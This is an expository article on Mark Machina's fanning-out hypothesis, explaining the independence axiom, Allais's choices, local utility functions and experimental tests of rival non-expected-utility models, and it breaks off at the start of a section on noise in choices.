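# Machina's fanning-out hypothesis: explaining Allais's choices without the independence axiom

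## Expected utility, the independence axiom and Allais's choices

Machina's fanning-out hypothesis is a claim about how people's choices between risky options depart from expected utility theory, economists' standard account of such choices since the 1950s. The economist Mark Machina proposed it in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982). It concerns the shape of indifference curves, the lines that join options a person finds equally good. Machina meant it to explain, among other things, a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais had devised thirty years earlier as an objection to the standard theory.

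In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If someone's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.8 and 1, then a 70% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.7. This person would choose a certain $1 million, with a utility of 0.8, over the gamble, even though the gamble pays $3.5 million on average.

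Starmer's *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000) traces expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain why people would pay only a small sum to enter a coin-tossing game whose average payoff is infinite. Economists made little use of it until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from conditions on preferences in the 1940s. Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities are not given, and it became the dominant economic model of individual decision-making, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

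### The axioms

Expected utility theory follows from four conditions on a person's preferences. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, also finds P at least as good as R.

Continuity rules out jumps in preference as probabilities change. If someone prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing, there must be some probability u at which a u chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, is as good to them as $1 million for certain. A cautious person's u might be 0.95 and a bolder person's 0.5.

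These three conditions guarantee a preference function V, which gives every lottery a number, with higher numbers for preferred lotteries, but they hardly restrict its form. The fourth condition, the independence axiom, does. Under this axiom, if a person prefers lottery P to lottery Q, they also prefer a mixture of P and any third lottery R to a mixture of Q and R in the same proportion. If they are indifferent between P and Q, they are also indifferent between the two mixtures.

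The usual argument for the independence axiom uses a coin toss. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble L, which has ten chances in eleven of paying $5 million and one chance in eleven of paying nothing. They must choose between two tickets. Both pay the same prize R if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one pays $1 million and the other pays L. The choice of ticket matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case the person has already said they prefer the $1 million. So they should take the $1 million ticket, whatever R is and however the coin is weighted.

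Paul Samuelson made this argument at a conference in Paris in 1952, as Mongin (2019) recounts in *The Allais paradox*. The argument contrasts the prizes in a gamble with ordinary goods, whose value can depend on what comes with them. A left shoe, for example, is worth more to someone who also has the right one. But a coin can't land both heads and tails, so nobody gets both prizes, and it seems to follow that neither prize can raise or lower the value of the other. Allais objected at the same conference that this reasoning applies after the toss, whereas the person has to choose before it. Whether rationality requires independence is still in dispute.

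Although the independence axiom is central to expected utility theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern never state it. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, they assumed it without realizing, by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries, and the condition first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash.

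What the axiom adds is that V must be linear in the probabilities, and three outcomes are enough to see why. Take any lottery with probability p1 of nothing, p2 of $1 million and p3 of $5 million. By continuity, $1 million is exactly as good as a u chance of $5 million with nothing otherwise. By independence, swapping the one for the other inside the lottery leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was. After the swap only two outcomes remain, and the probability of $5 million is p3 + u·p2. Between two such lotteries the person prefers the one with the better chance of $5 million, which also follows from independence. So the person ranks all lotteries by

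V = p3 + u·p2,

and this is expected utility, with utilities 0 for nothing, u for $1 million and 1 for $5 million. (Any increasing transformation of V gives the same ranking. "Linear" means that V can take this form.) Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, calls independence the cornerstone of the theory for this reason: without it, almost any pattern of consistent ranking is allowed.

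### The probability triangle

A diagram can show the restriction for lotteries over three fixed outcomes, x1, x2 and x3, ordered from worst to best. The three probabilities sum to one, so two of them describe a lottery completely. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, p1, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best, p3. Every lottery is then a point in a right-angled triangle. The corners represent getting x2 for certain (bottom left), x1 for certain (bottom right) and x3 for certain (top).

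Moving up in the triangle shifts probability from x2 to x3, and moving left shifts it from x1 to x2. Both moves improve the lottery. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it can be formed from the other by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones, so the lotteries that dominate a given point are those above it, to its left, or both. Nearly everyone in this literature, including Starmer, thinks a satisfactory theory should have people prefer dominating lotteries. Preferred indifference curves therefore lie to the northwest, and each curve slopes upwards.

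For an expected utility maximiser, an indifference curve collects the points where

p1·U(x1) + (1 − p1 − p3)·U(x2) + p3·U(x3) = constant.

Raise p1 by a small amount and the left side falls by that amount times U(x2) − U(x1). To restore it, p3 must rise, and each unit of p3 adds U(x3) − U(x2). The slope of the curve is therefore

[U(x2) − U(x1)] / [U(x3) − U(x2)].

This expression contains no probabilities, so the slope is the same at every point in the triangle and the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. This is the independence axiom in graphical form. It is a strong condition because the slope alone determines every choice the person will make among these lotteries.

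The slope of the indifference curves measures aversion to risk. It is the amount of probability that must move from the middle outcome to the best one to make up for each unit that moves from the middle to the worst. When the outcomes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the slope is u/(1 − u), which is 4 for the person with u = 0.8 and 19 for someone with u = 0.95. For a person who cares only about average winnings, the slope is 1/4, because moving one unit of probability from $1 million to nothing loses $1 million, while moving one unit from $1 million to $5 million gains $4 million. Moving northeast along a line of slope 1/4 makes both extreme outcomes more likely but leaves average winnings unchanged. Anyone with steeper curves dislikes every such move, which is what economists mean by risk aversion.

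Of two risk-averse people facing the same outcomes, the one with the more concave utility function has the steeper indifference curves. Machina points out that the slope minus 1 is the discrete counterpart of the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, −U″(x)/U′(x).

### Allais's choices

Allais wrote his problem in 1952 with prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs. Most later writers put it in dollars. The first choice is between a1, which gives $1 million for certain, and a2, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a3, a 10% chance of $5 million, and a4, an 11% chance of $1 million.

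| Lottery | Probability of $0 | Probability of $1 million | Probability of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| a3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| a4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

Machina reports that experimenters have repeatedly found the most common pattern of answers to be a1 in the first choice and a3 in the second. In the first choice, even a 1% risk of losing a certain $1 million feels like a lot. In the second, the person will most likely win nothing either way, 10% and 11% chances of winning look much alike, and $5 million looks much better than $1 million.

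No utility function produces it. Preferring a1 to a2 requires

U(1M) > 0.10·U(5M) + 0.89·U(1M) + 0.01·U(0),

and subtracting 0.89·U(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11·U(1M) > 0.10·U(5M) + 0.01·U(0).

Preferring a3 to a4 requires

0.10·U(5M) + 0.90·U(0) > 0.11·U(1M) + 0.89·U(0),

and subtracting 0.89·U(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·U(5M) + 0.01·U(0) > 0.11·U(1M),

the exact reverse. On the scale where nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, an expected utility maximiser takes a1 and a4 if u is above 10/11, and a2 and a3 if u is below it. The size of the prizes and the person's wealth or temperament can move u about, but u cannot be on both sides of 10/11.

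The algebra counts against expected utility as a whole. Mongin spells out the further step needed to show that the choices violate independence in particular. All four lotteries can be rewritten as mixtures using the gamble L from the coin toss, which gives ten chances in eleven of $5 million and otherwise nothing. An 11% chance of L is a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. So in a1 and a2, 89% of the probability goes to $1 million, and the remaining 11% goes to $1 million in a1 and to L in a2. In a4 and a3, 89% goes to nothing, and the remaining 11% goes to $1 million in a4 and to L in a3. Under independence the shared 89% is irrelevant, so both choices reduce to $1 million against L, and a person should choose the same way each time.

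This rewriting assumes that people treat a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Someone could keep independence and give up that assumption instead. Most theorists have kept the assumption and given up independence, partly because, as Mongin notes, this makes the mathematics of the alternative theories easier. That reason is pragmatic, so the diagnosis that independence fails is a little less secure than textbooks suggest.

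The first and last columns of the table give the coordinates (p1, p3) of the four lotteries in the triangle: a1 is at (0, 0), a2 at (0.01, 0.10), a3 at (0.90, 0.10) and a4 at (0.89, 0). They form a parallelogram, since the moves from a1 to a2 and from a4 to a3 are both 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, a slope of 10. If a person's indifference curves are parallel lines steeper than 10, a2 lies below the curve through a1 and a3 lies below the curve through a4, so the person takes a1 and a4. If the lines are flatter than 10, the person takes a2 and a3. A person who takes a1 and a3 must have curves that are steeper than 10 near the bottom-left corner and flatter than 10 near the bottom-right.

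### The common consequence and common ratio effects

Allais's choices are one case of a wider pattern called the common consequence effect. Let k be a sure amount and A a risky lottery with outcomes both above and below k. One option gives k with probability p, and the other gives A with probability p. With the remaining probability, both give the same thing, the common consequence. The independence axiom implies that the choice between them cannot depend on the common consequence. However, people tend to choose the option with k when the common consequence is good and the option with A when it is bad, where the good consequence stochastically dominates the bad one. In Allais's problem, k is $1 million, A is L, p is 0.11, and the common consequence changes from $1 million to nothing. The general definition does not require any option to be certain.

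Allais also found a second pattern, the common ratio effect. The best-known figures come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. In their first problem, 80% of subjects chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, which divides every chance of winning by four, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first majority choice requires U(3,000) > 0.80·U(4,000). The second requires 0.20·U(4,000) > 0.25·U(3,000), and multiplying through by four gives 0.80·U(4,000) > U(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

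In general, one option offers a larger chance p of a smaller prize and the other a smaller chance q of a larger prize. Under expected utility, multiplying both chances by the same factor between 0 and 1 does not change which option is preferred, because the factor cancels. But people tend to switch from the safer option to the riskier one as the chances shrink. Certainty may strengthen this effect, but the effect also occurs when neither option is certain. In another pair of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, which Machina cites, 86% preferred a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, while 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000.

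The two effects are closely related, as the triangle for nothing, 3,000 and 4,000 shows. The sure 3,000 sits at (0, 0) and the 80% chance of 4,000 at (0.20, 0.80), so the segment between them has slope 4. The scaled-down pair sits at (0.75, 0) and (0.80, 0.20), on a segment a quarter as long with the same slope. The majority answers again fit indifference curves that are steeper than the segment near the bottom-left corner and flatter than it near the bottom-right, where the worst outcome is likely. Machina proposed that both effects have a single cause, which is that indifference curves fan out across the triangle and grow steeper towards the better lotteries.

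## Local utility functions and the fanning-out hypothesis

In his 1982 paper, Machina set out to show that the tools of expected utility theory work without the independence axiom, for any preferences that vary smoothly with the probabilities. He also proposed a particular shape for those preferences, which would account for Allais's choices and for some older puzzles, such as Bernoulli's coin-tossing game and people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The proposed shape is a conjecture about people, and the mathematical method would still be valid if the conjecture were wrong.

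### Local utility functions

Under expected utility, the preference function V is linear in the probabilities, and each outcome's utility is the coefficient on its probability. Suppose instead that V is curved but smooth, with no jumps or kinks. Any smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance, so a person with smooth preferences ranks small changes from any given lottery almost exactly as some expected utility maximiser would.

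Write F0 for the starting lottery and F for another one nearby. Machina expands V around F0 as

V(F) − V(F0) = ∫ U(x; F0) [dF(x) − dF0(x)] + a remainder,

where the remainder shrinks faster than the distance between the two lotteries. If the lotteries have a finite list of outcomes, the integral is a sum: multiply the change in each outcome's probability by U(x; F0) and add up the results. The function U(x; F0) is the local utility function at F0. It measures how fast V rises as x becomes more likely. Adding a constant to it makes no difference, because changes in probability always sum to zero. At a different starting lottery the local utility function may be different, and expected utility is the special case in which it is the same everywhere.

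In the probability triangle, the indifference curves can now bend. Draw the tangent to the curve through F0 and fill the triangle with lines parallel to it. Those lines are the indifference curves of the expected utility maximiser who agrees with this person about small changes from F0. Their slope comes from the same formula as before, with local utilities in place of ordinary ones:

[U(x2; F0) − U(x1; F0)] / [U(x3; F0) − U(x2; F0)].

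### An agent who makes Allais's choices

The simplest step beyond a linear function is a quadratic one. One of Machina's examples is

V(F) = E[R] + (E[S])²/2,

where R and S are two functions of the outcome and E means the average over the lottery. Making x slightly more likely raises the first term at the rate R(x) and the second at the rate S(x)·E[S], so the local utility function is

U(x; F) = R(x) + S(x)·E[S].

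Suppose R and S take the values below. E[S] is 2 at a1 (a certain $1 million) and 0.22 at a4 (an 11% chance of $1 million). The last two columns show the resulting local utilities.

| Outcome | R | S | Local utility at a1 | Local utility at a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.44 |
| $5 million | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.662 |

This person makes Allais's choices. V is 3.000 for a1 and 2.990 for a2, so they take the certain $1 million. V is 0.142 for a3 and 0.134 for a4, so in the other problem they take the 10% chance of $5 million. The indifference curve has a slope of 5/0.4 = 12.5 at a1 and 1.44/0.222, or about 6.5, at a4. The line joining the two options in each problem has a slope of 10, which is between those two slopes.

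The slope changes because S is more risk averse than R. With R alone as the utility function, the slope would be 5 everywhere, and with S alone it would be 20. The weight on S in the local utility function is E[S], which rises as the lottery improves, so this person is more risk averse when choosing among better lotteries.

Local utility also approximates the change in V well for both choices. Moving from a1 to a2 shifts 0.10 of probability from $1 million to $5 million, which adds 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. It also shifts 0.01 from $1 million to nothing, which subtracts 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The estimated change in V is therefore −0.01000, and the true change is −0.00995.

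### From small changes to large ones

Over long distances the approximation breaks down. Going from a4 to a1 moves 0.89 of probability from nothing to $1 million. Valued at a4's local utilities, the move is worth 0.89 × 1.44, or about 1.28, but V actually rises by 2.87. To get the exact figure, make the move in many tiny steps and update the local utility function at each one. If Fα is the mixture that gives F with weight α and F0 with weight 1 − α, then

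V(F) − V(F0) = ∫₀¹ { ∫ U(x; Fα) [dF(x) − dF0(x)] } dα.

In the example, E[S] is 0.22 + 1.78α at a fraction α of the way from a4 to a1, so $1 million has a local utility of 1.44 + 3.56α. Its average over the path is 3.22, and 0.89 × 3.22 = 2.87, as it should be.

The path formula lets us compare lotteries globally using local conditions. If the expression in curly brackets is positive at every step, V(F) is greater than V(F0), however far apart the lotteries are. Machina used this to extend three standard results.

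**Stochastic dominance.** V never assigns a dominated lottery a higher value than the lottery that dominates it if and only if every local utility function is increasing. Moving to a dominating lottery means shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones, and each small shift raises V when the local utility functions are increasing. If some local utility function instead fell between two outcomes, a small shift of probability from the worse outcome to the better one, starting from that function's lottery, would lower V.

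A mean-preserving spread moves probability outwards from the middle of a lottery without changing its average. A person is risk averse, in the sense of disliking every such spread, if and only if every local utility function is concave. In the triangle, this requires indifference curves that are steeper everywhere than the lines of constant average winnings, though they need not be straight.

Ann is more risk averse than Bob if and only if, at every lottery, her local utility function is more concave than his. Equivalently, her −U″/U′ is at least as high as his at every outcome. In terms of behaviour, Ann must never prefer a spread that comes with just enough compensation to leave Bob indifferent.

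These conditions are harder to check than the usual ones because they apply to a whole family of functions, but they cover far more kinds of preference. The familiar theorems are the special case in which all the local utility functions coincide. Many formulas also carry over. *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* (Machina 2000) gives the example of adding a small sure sum to every outcome. V then rises at a rate equal to expected marginal utility for an expected utility maximiser, and expected marginal local utility for a person with smooth preferences.

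### Hypothesis II

Smoothness and respect for dominance leave Allais's choices possible, but they don't predict them. For that Machina added Hypothesis II: if F* stochastically dominates F, then

−U″(x; F*)/U′(x; F*) ≥ −U″(x; F)/U′(x; F) at every outcome x.

The better the lottery a person starts from, the more risk averse they are about small changes to it. (Hypothesis I concerns the typical shape of a single local utility function. Machina needed it, together with Hypothesis II, to explain why people both insure and gamble.)

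Hypothesis II implies fanning out. The local utility functions become more concave towards the northwest of the triangle, where the dominating lotteries lie, so the indifference curves become steeper in that direction. The inequality is weak, so it also allows the parallel indifference curves of expected utility as a borderline case.

The common consequence effect has the closest connection to the hypothesis. Within one triangle, the pair of lotteries with the better common consequence lies to the northwest, where the curves are steeper. Machina proved the stronger result that Hypothesis II is equivalent to the common consequence effect for arbitrary lotteries, including ones with a continuous range of outcomes. Finding that people reliably show the reverse effect would therefore refute Hypothesis II.

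Hypothesis II implies the common ratio effect, again because the scaled-down pair lies where the curves are flatter. The person in the worked example prefers $1 million for certain to a 92% chance of $5 million (V is 3.000 against 2.970). When both chances are divided by ten, they prefer the 9.2% chance of $5 million to the 10% chance of $1 million (0.129 against 0.120).

Machina also derived a pattern he called oversensitivity to changes in the probabilities of unlikely, outlying events. An outcome is outlying when most of the probability lies far away from it. Going from a1 to a4, winning nothing stops being outlying, so the person cares less about an extra 1% chance of it. The person cares more about a 10% chance of $5 million, which has become more outlying because most of the probability has moved further from it. Machina measured sensitivity by the slope of the indifference curve and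 showed that the general form of this condition is also equivalent to the common consequence effect.

Researchers found the remaining pattern, the utility evaluation effect, when they tried to measure people's utility functions. In one common method, the researcher sets the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of winning a large prize M at 1, and picks a probability p. The researcher asks what sure amount is as good as a p chance of M, and assigns that amount a utility of p. The researcher then asks the same about a p chance of the first amount, assigns the answer a utility of p², and so on. An expected utility maximiser would produce the same curve whatever p the researcher used, but real subjects tend to produce higher curves when p is higher.

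To see why fanning out would do this, suppose someone finds $400 for certain as good as a 50% chance of $1,000. By independence, they would find a 50% chance of $400 as good as a 25% chance of $1,000. If their indifference curves fan out, they prefer the 25% chance of $1,000, so they value it at a larger sure amount than the 50% chance of $400. The method assigns a utility of 0.25 to the smaller sure amount when p is 0.5 and to the larger one when p is 0.25. The utility curve for p = 0.5 therefore reaches 0.25 at a smaller amount, and so it lies higher at that point.

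The evidence for this effect was thin. Machina relied mainly on a 1974 study by Karmarkar with four subjects, three of whom showed the pattern clearly. In a 1982 study, McCord and de Neufville found that most of their subjects' curves for p = 1/4 lay below those for p = 1/2, as predicted, but the curves for p = 3/4 lay above and below them in equal numbers.

Machina also wanted the hypothesis to make new predictions, so he applied it to a problem about accidents that the economist Kenneth Arrow had posed. Suppose someone faces a 2% chance of a loss, and would accept a slightly larger loss if its probability fell by 0.1 percentage points. At a 4% chance, expected utility implies that they would need a fall of 0.2 points to accept the same increase in the loss, because the required fall is proportional to the initial probability. Under Hypothesis II, a smaller fall would be enough, because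 the higher chance of an accident makes the starting lottery worse and so makes the person less risk averse. This prediction is weaker than exact proportionality, but data could still contradict it.

The theorems about dominance and risk aversion do not use Hypothesis II. If R were the more risk-averse function in the quadratic example, the curves would fan in, but all three theorems would still hold. Machina expected that later experiments might contradict the hypothesis and did not think the method depended on the outcome. By 2000, Machina acknowledged that experimenters had found a more varied pattern of violations.

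### How much does smoothness assume?

The method depends on smoothness, and the 1982 paper assumes a strong form of it called Fréchet differentiability. The distance between two lotteries is the area between their cumulative distributions, the curves that show the probability of getting each amount or less. The remainder in Machina's expansion must shrink faster than this distance, however the lotteries differ. By this measure, a 50% chance of $100 is close to a 50% chance of $101, so the assumption restricts how V responds to small changes in prizes as well as probabilities.

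Safra and Segal (2001), in *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption*, showed that this assumption has consequences for insurance. People with such preferences have second-order risk aversion: the amount they would pay to avoid a small risk shrinks with the square of its size, so halving the stakes cuts it to about a quarter. Suppose someone is fully insured and pays a surcharge above the expected loss on each extra dollar of cover. If they give up a few dollars of cover, they save money in proportion to the number of dollars, but the amount they would pay to avoid the added risk is proportional to the square of that number, which makes it much less than the saving when the reduction is small. They should therefore buy full cover only if the last dollar of it carries no surcharge.

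Safra and Segal also considered people whose attitude to risk stays the same when every prize rises by the same sum or by the same factor. For them, Fréchet differentiability is equivalent to caring only about average winnings. The amount they would pay to avoid a risk doubles when the stakes double, so it is a fixed proportion of the stakes. Under second-order risk aversion, that proportion must approach zero as the stakes shrink, and since it is fixed, it must be zero at all stakes.

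In practice, people often buy full insurance at prices well above the expected loss. Machina accepts this and attributes it to their beliefs about the probability of loss. If the actuarial probability of art theft is 0.005 and insurance carries a 20% surcharge, any risk averter with smooth preferences who puts the probability at 0.006 or more will insure fully. Optimistic beliefs could likewise explain why others turn down subsidised insurance, which risk aversion cannot explain in any of the models Machina compares.

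This reply is plausible, but it's hard to test with insurance data, which rarely show what buyers believed. It also doesn't apply in laboratory experiments where the experimenter states the probabilities. But expected utility with a smooth utility function has the same implication, and a kink in the utility function produces full insurance only at one level of wealth. The objection therefore favours models in which people are averse even to very small risks, rather than a return to expected utility.

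Much of the method also works in those models. Machina credits Chew, Karni and Safra with showing in 1987 that most of the basic results hold under weaker kinds of smoothness. One of these, Gateaux differentiability, only requires V to change smoothly as one lottery is gradually mixed into another. The results that fail are mostly those about small changes in prizes, such as the formula for the value of a sure sum.

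Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, described preferences that no differentiable V can represent. They satisfy betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, so their indifference curves are straight lines, though not necessarily parallel. In Dekel's example, each line runs from one edge of the triangle to another. The function that maps each line's endpoint on the first edge to its endpoint on the second is continuous and increasing, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. If V were differentiable, its rate of change along the first edge would equal its rate of change along the second multiplied by that slope, and so would be zero almost everywhere. V would then be constant along the first edge, which is impossible because the person prefers every point on that edge to those below it.

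Machina calls the example ingenious but sees little reason to expect anyone to have such preferences. Dekel had already found a way round the problem. For each indifference line, labelled v, Dekel fills the triangle with lines parallel to it and finds the utility function u(x, v) of the expected utility maximiser with those indifference lines. The person respects stochastic dominance if and only if u(x, v) increases with x for every v, and is risk averse if u(x, v) is concave in x for every v. This method gives something very like local utility without differentiating V.

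*A New Look at Local Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2014) brought these cases together by using Gateaux derivatives to reprove Machina's theorems about dominance and risk aversion in versions that also cover Dekel's preferences. It also extended the comparison of two people for the case in which one maximises expected utility. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2024) later developed the underlying calculus in general form. Statisticians had long used the same derivative to measure how much a statistic changes when a little probability is added at one value.

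The 2014 paper also explains what the local utility functions mean together. The independence axiom requires that someone who finds P at least as good as Q would still do so after mixing both with any third lottery in any proportion. For a person who violates the axiom, this holds for only some pairs. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that these are exactly the pairs for which every local utility function gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q.

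For the person in the worked example, the indifference slopes within the triangle run from 5 to about 12.7. All the local utility functions rank $1 million for certain above any chance of $5 million smaller than about 83%, and below any chance larger than about 93%. Mixing in other lotteries over the same three prizes can reverse this person's choice only when the chance of $5 million lies between those two figures. The gamble L in Allais's problem falls within this range, with ten chances in eleven of $5 million, or about 91%.

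## What experiments found and how rival models compare

Fanning out is one of several ways to account for Allais's choices, which restrict the slope of the indifference curves only near the two bottom corners of the probability triangle. By the end of the 1980s, economists had several models that fitted these choices but predicted different curves in the rest of the triangle. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, derived the curves for most of these models and ran an experiment to distinguish between them.

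### What the rival models predict

Weighted utility, which Chew and MacCrimmon proposed in 1979, gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility u:

V = (p1·w1·u1 + p2·w2·u2 + p3·w3·u3) / (p1·w1 + p2·w2 + p3·w3).

Equal weights bring back expected utility. Multiplying both sides by the denominator shows that, for any fixed value v of V, the equation is linear in the probabilities, so the indifference curves are straight. With u1 = 0, u3 = 1 and w1 = w3 = 1, which involves no loss of generality, the slope of the line at value v is

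[w2·u2 + (1 − w2)·v] / [1 − w2·u2 − (1 − w2)·v].

The indifference lines fan out if w2 is below 1 and fan in if it is above 1. Someone with u2 = 0.92 and w2 = 0.9 makes Allais's choices, preferring a1 to a2 (V is 0.920 versus 0.919) and a3 to a4 (0.100 versus 0.092).

Weighted utility satisfies betweenness. Dekel's implicit expected utility is more general and assumes little beyond betweenness. It assigns a separate utility function to each indifference line, so v = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ, v), and the slope can change in any way from one line to the next. Camerer points out that this leaves the straightness of the lines as the only new thing to test.

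Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) also has straight lines, but it commits itself to a pattern. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, and disappointments count 1 + β times as much as pleasant surprises. The value v of a lottery solves

Σ pᵢ(uᵢ − v) over the better outcomes = (1 + β) · Σ pᵢ(v − uᵢ) over the worse ones.

Under disappointment aversion, a chance p of a prize H, with nothing otherwise and u(0) = 0, has the value v = p·u(H)/[1 + β(1 − p)]. Take Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem and let utility equal money. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200/(1 + 0.2β), which is less than the sure 3,000 whenever β is above 1/3. The 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 800/(1 + 0.8β), which for every positive β is more than the 750/(1 + 0.75β) that the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth. So disappointment aversion produces the common ratio effect even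 when utility is linear. In the triangle, the lines fan out up to the one through the sure middle outcome. Beyond it they fan in, because the middle outcome is now a disappointment.

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation, the 1979 version of prospect theory, replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p). This can make a dominated lottery look better than the one that dominates it. Suppose π(0.01) = 0.05 and π(0.02) = 0.08, so that small chances get too much weight, and let value equal money. A 2% chance of $100 is then worth 8. Splitting it into a 1% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $99 makes the lottery worse but raises its value to 9.95. Machina's approach requires preferences to respect dominance, which rules out this form. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people spot dominated options and discard them before weighing the rest. Camerer notes that discarding them can produce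 intransitive choices when the dominance is indirect.

John Quiggin had found a better repair by 1982, which is to transform cumulative probabilities. In his rank-dependent utility,

V = g(p1)·u1 + [g(p1 + p2) − g(p1)]·u2 + [1 − g(p1 + p2)]·u3,

where g is increasing, g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Moving probability to a better outcome lowers the chance of ending up at or below some amount, and this can only raise V. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the same device in 1992 for cumulative prospect theory, applying the weights to the chance of winning at least a given amount. In the example, the $100 prize keeps its weight of 0.05, but the $99 prize gets only 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. The split gamble is worth 7.97, less than 8, as it should be.

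The slope of a rank-dependent indifference curve is

[g′(p1)·(u2 − u1)] / [g′(1 − p3)·(u3 − u2)].

If g is concave, the slope is largest at the bottom-left corner and falls along both edges leading away from it. On the hypotenuse, p1 equals 1 − p3, so the g′ terms cancel and the slope is constant.

The table shows how the slope changes as one moves towards better lotteries along each side of the triangle. The entries for the 1979 theory assume that π is convex except near 0 and 1, and ignore its jumps at the edges.

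| Model | Leftwards along the bottom edge | Up the left edge | Up the hypotenuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | constant | constant | constant |
| Fanning out; weighted utility with w2 < 1 | steeper | steeper | steeper |
| Disappointment aversion, β > 0 | steeper | flatter | steeper, then flatter |
| Rank-dependent utility, concave g | steeper | flatter | constant |
| Prospect theory (1979) | steeper | flatter | flatter |

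Every model that handles Allais's choices gives the same answer for the bottom edge, so only experiments elsewhere in the triangle can separate them.

### Where the curves fan out and where they fan in

Camerer asked 355 MBA students to choose between the two lotteries in each of several pairs spread around the triangle. The riskier lottery in each pair had a 10 or 20 percentage point higher chance of each extreme outcome and a correspondingly lower chance of the middle one. The outcomes were large gains ($0, $10,000 and $25,000), small gains ($0, $5 and $10) or small losses (−$10, −$5 and $0). Some students played one of their small gambles for real money.

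With large gains, the curves fanned out strongly along the bottom edge. Camerer found little systematic fanning in either direction on the left edge or the hypotenuse, although other experiments of the period found fanning in on the left edge. Camerer also looked at each student's answers to sets of three pairs along the edges:

| Outcomes | Fits expected utility | Fits only fanning out | Fits only fanning in |
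|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains | 31% | 53% | 7% |
| Small gains | 33% | 36% | 14% |
| Small losses | 40% | 15% | 29% |

If everyone had followed expected utility with an ordinary amount of inconsistency, about 66% of the answers would have fit the theory. Fanning out does well for large gains, but it does worse than fanning in for losses. Models with straight indifference curves also had trouble, since many students ranked a mixture of two lotteries above both lotteries or below both.

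The same difficulty with losses appeared in another study. Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald had already shown that rats choosing between food rewards violate independence much as people do. In *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves* (1990), they tested rats and people with losses, using real losses for the people. Both species showed the usual common ratio effect, but their indifference curves systematically failed to fan out in the bottom-right corner of the triangle. They concluded that fanning out could not satisfactorily explain the violations. That seems right for Hypothesis II, which covers every part of the triangle and makes no exception for losses.

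Other researchers tried to draw the indifference curves directly. Hey and Strazzera (1989), in *Estimation of indifference curves in the Marschak‐Machina triangle*, interviewed people to estimate each person's curves and found that most were nearly consistent with expected utility. A 2018 experiment in Warsaw suggests how this could be true even though Allais's choices are so common. 237 economics students stated the guaranteed sum they found as good as each of 67 lotteries paying 0, 150 or 300 złoty. Joining lotteries with the same average answer gives a contour map of the triangle.

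In the middle of the map, the curves were parallel straight lines with a slope of 1.14. The slope was 1.45 nearer the bottom edge and 0.87 nearer the left edge, so the curves fanned in slightly. But right at the bottom edge, where the chance of the best outcome was between 0 and 1%, the slope dropped to 0.07, and right at the left edge, where the chance of the worst outcome was between 0 and 1%, it rose to 6.79. Raising the chance of winning 300 złoty from 0 to 1% greatly increased a lottery's value, and raising the chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1% greatly reduced it. Tripling the prizes produced the same pattern.

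All four of Allais's lotteries lie on an edge of the triangle or within one percentage point of it. On this evidence, what looks like fanning out across the whole triangle may largely be a reaction to outcomes becoming possible or impossible. John Conlisk's 1989 experiment supports this reading, because violations became rarer and stopped being systematic when he moved Allais's lotteries into the interior. A true jump at zero probability would also violate the smoothness that Machina's method needs. The Warsaw data can't show whether there is such a jump, because a very steep smooth curve between 0 and 1% would look the same. The map is also an average, and most individual students' answers were too noisy to show any pattern near the edges.

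### Is the common ratio effect only noise?

Noise in people's choices is a problem for the whole literature. Almost a third of Camerer's students changed their answer when they saw the same pair of gambles again, and such inconsistency can produce a pattern that looks like the common ratio effect.

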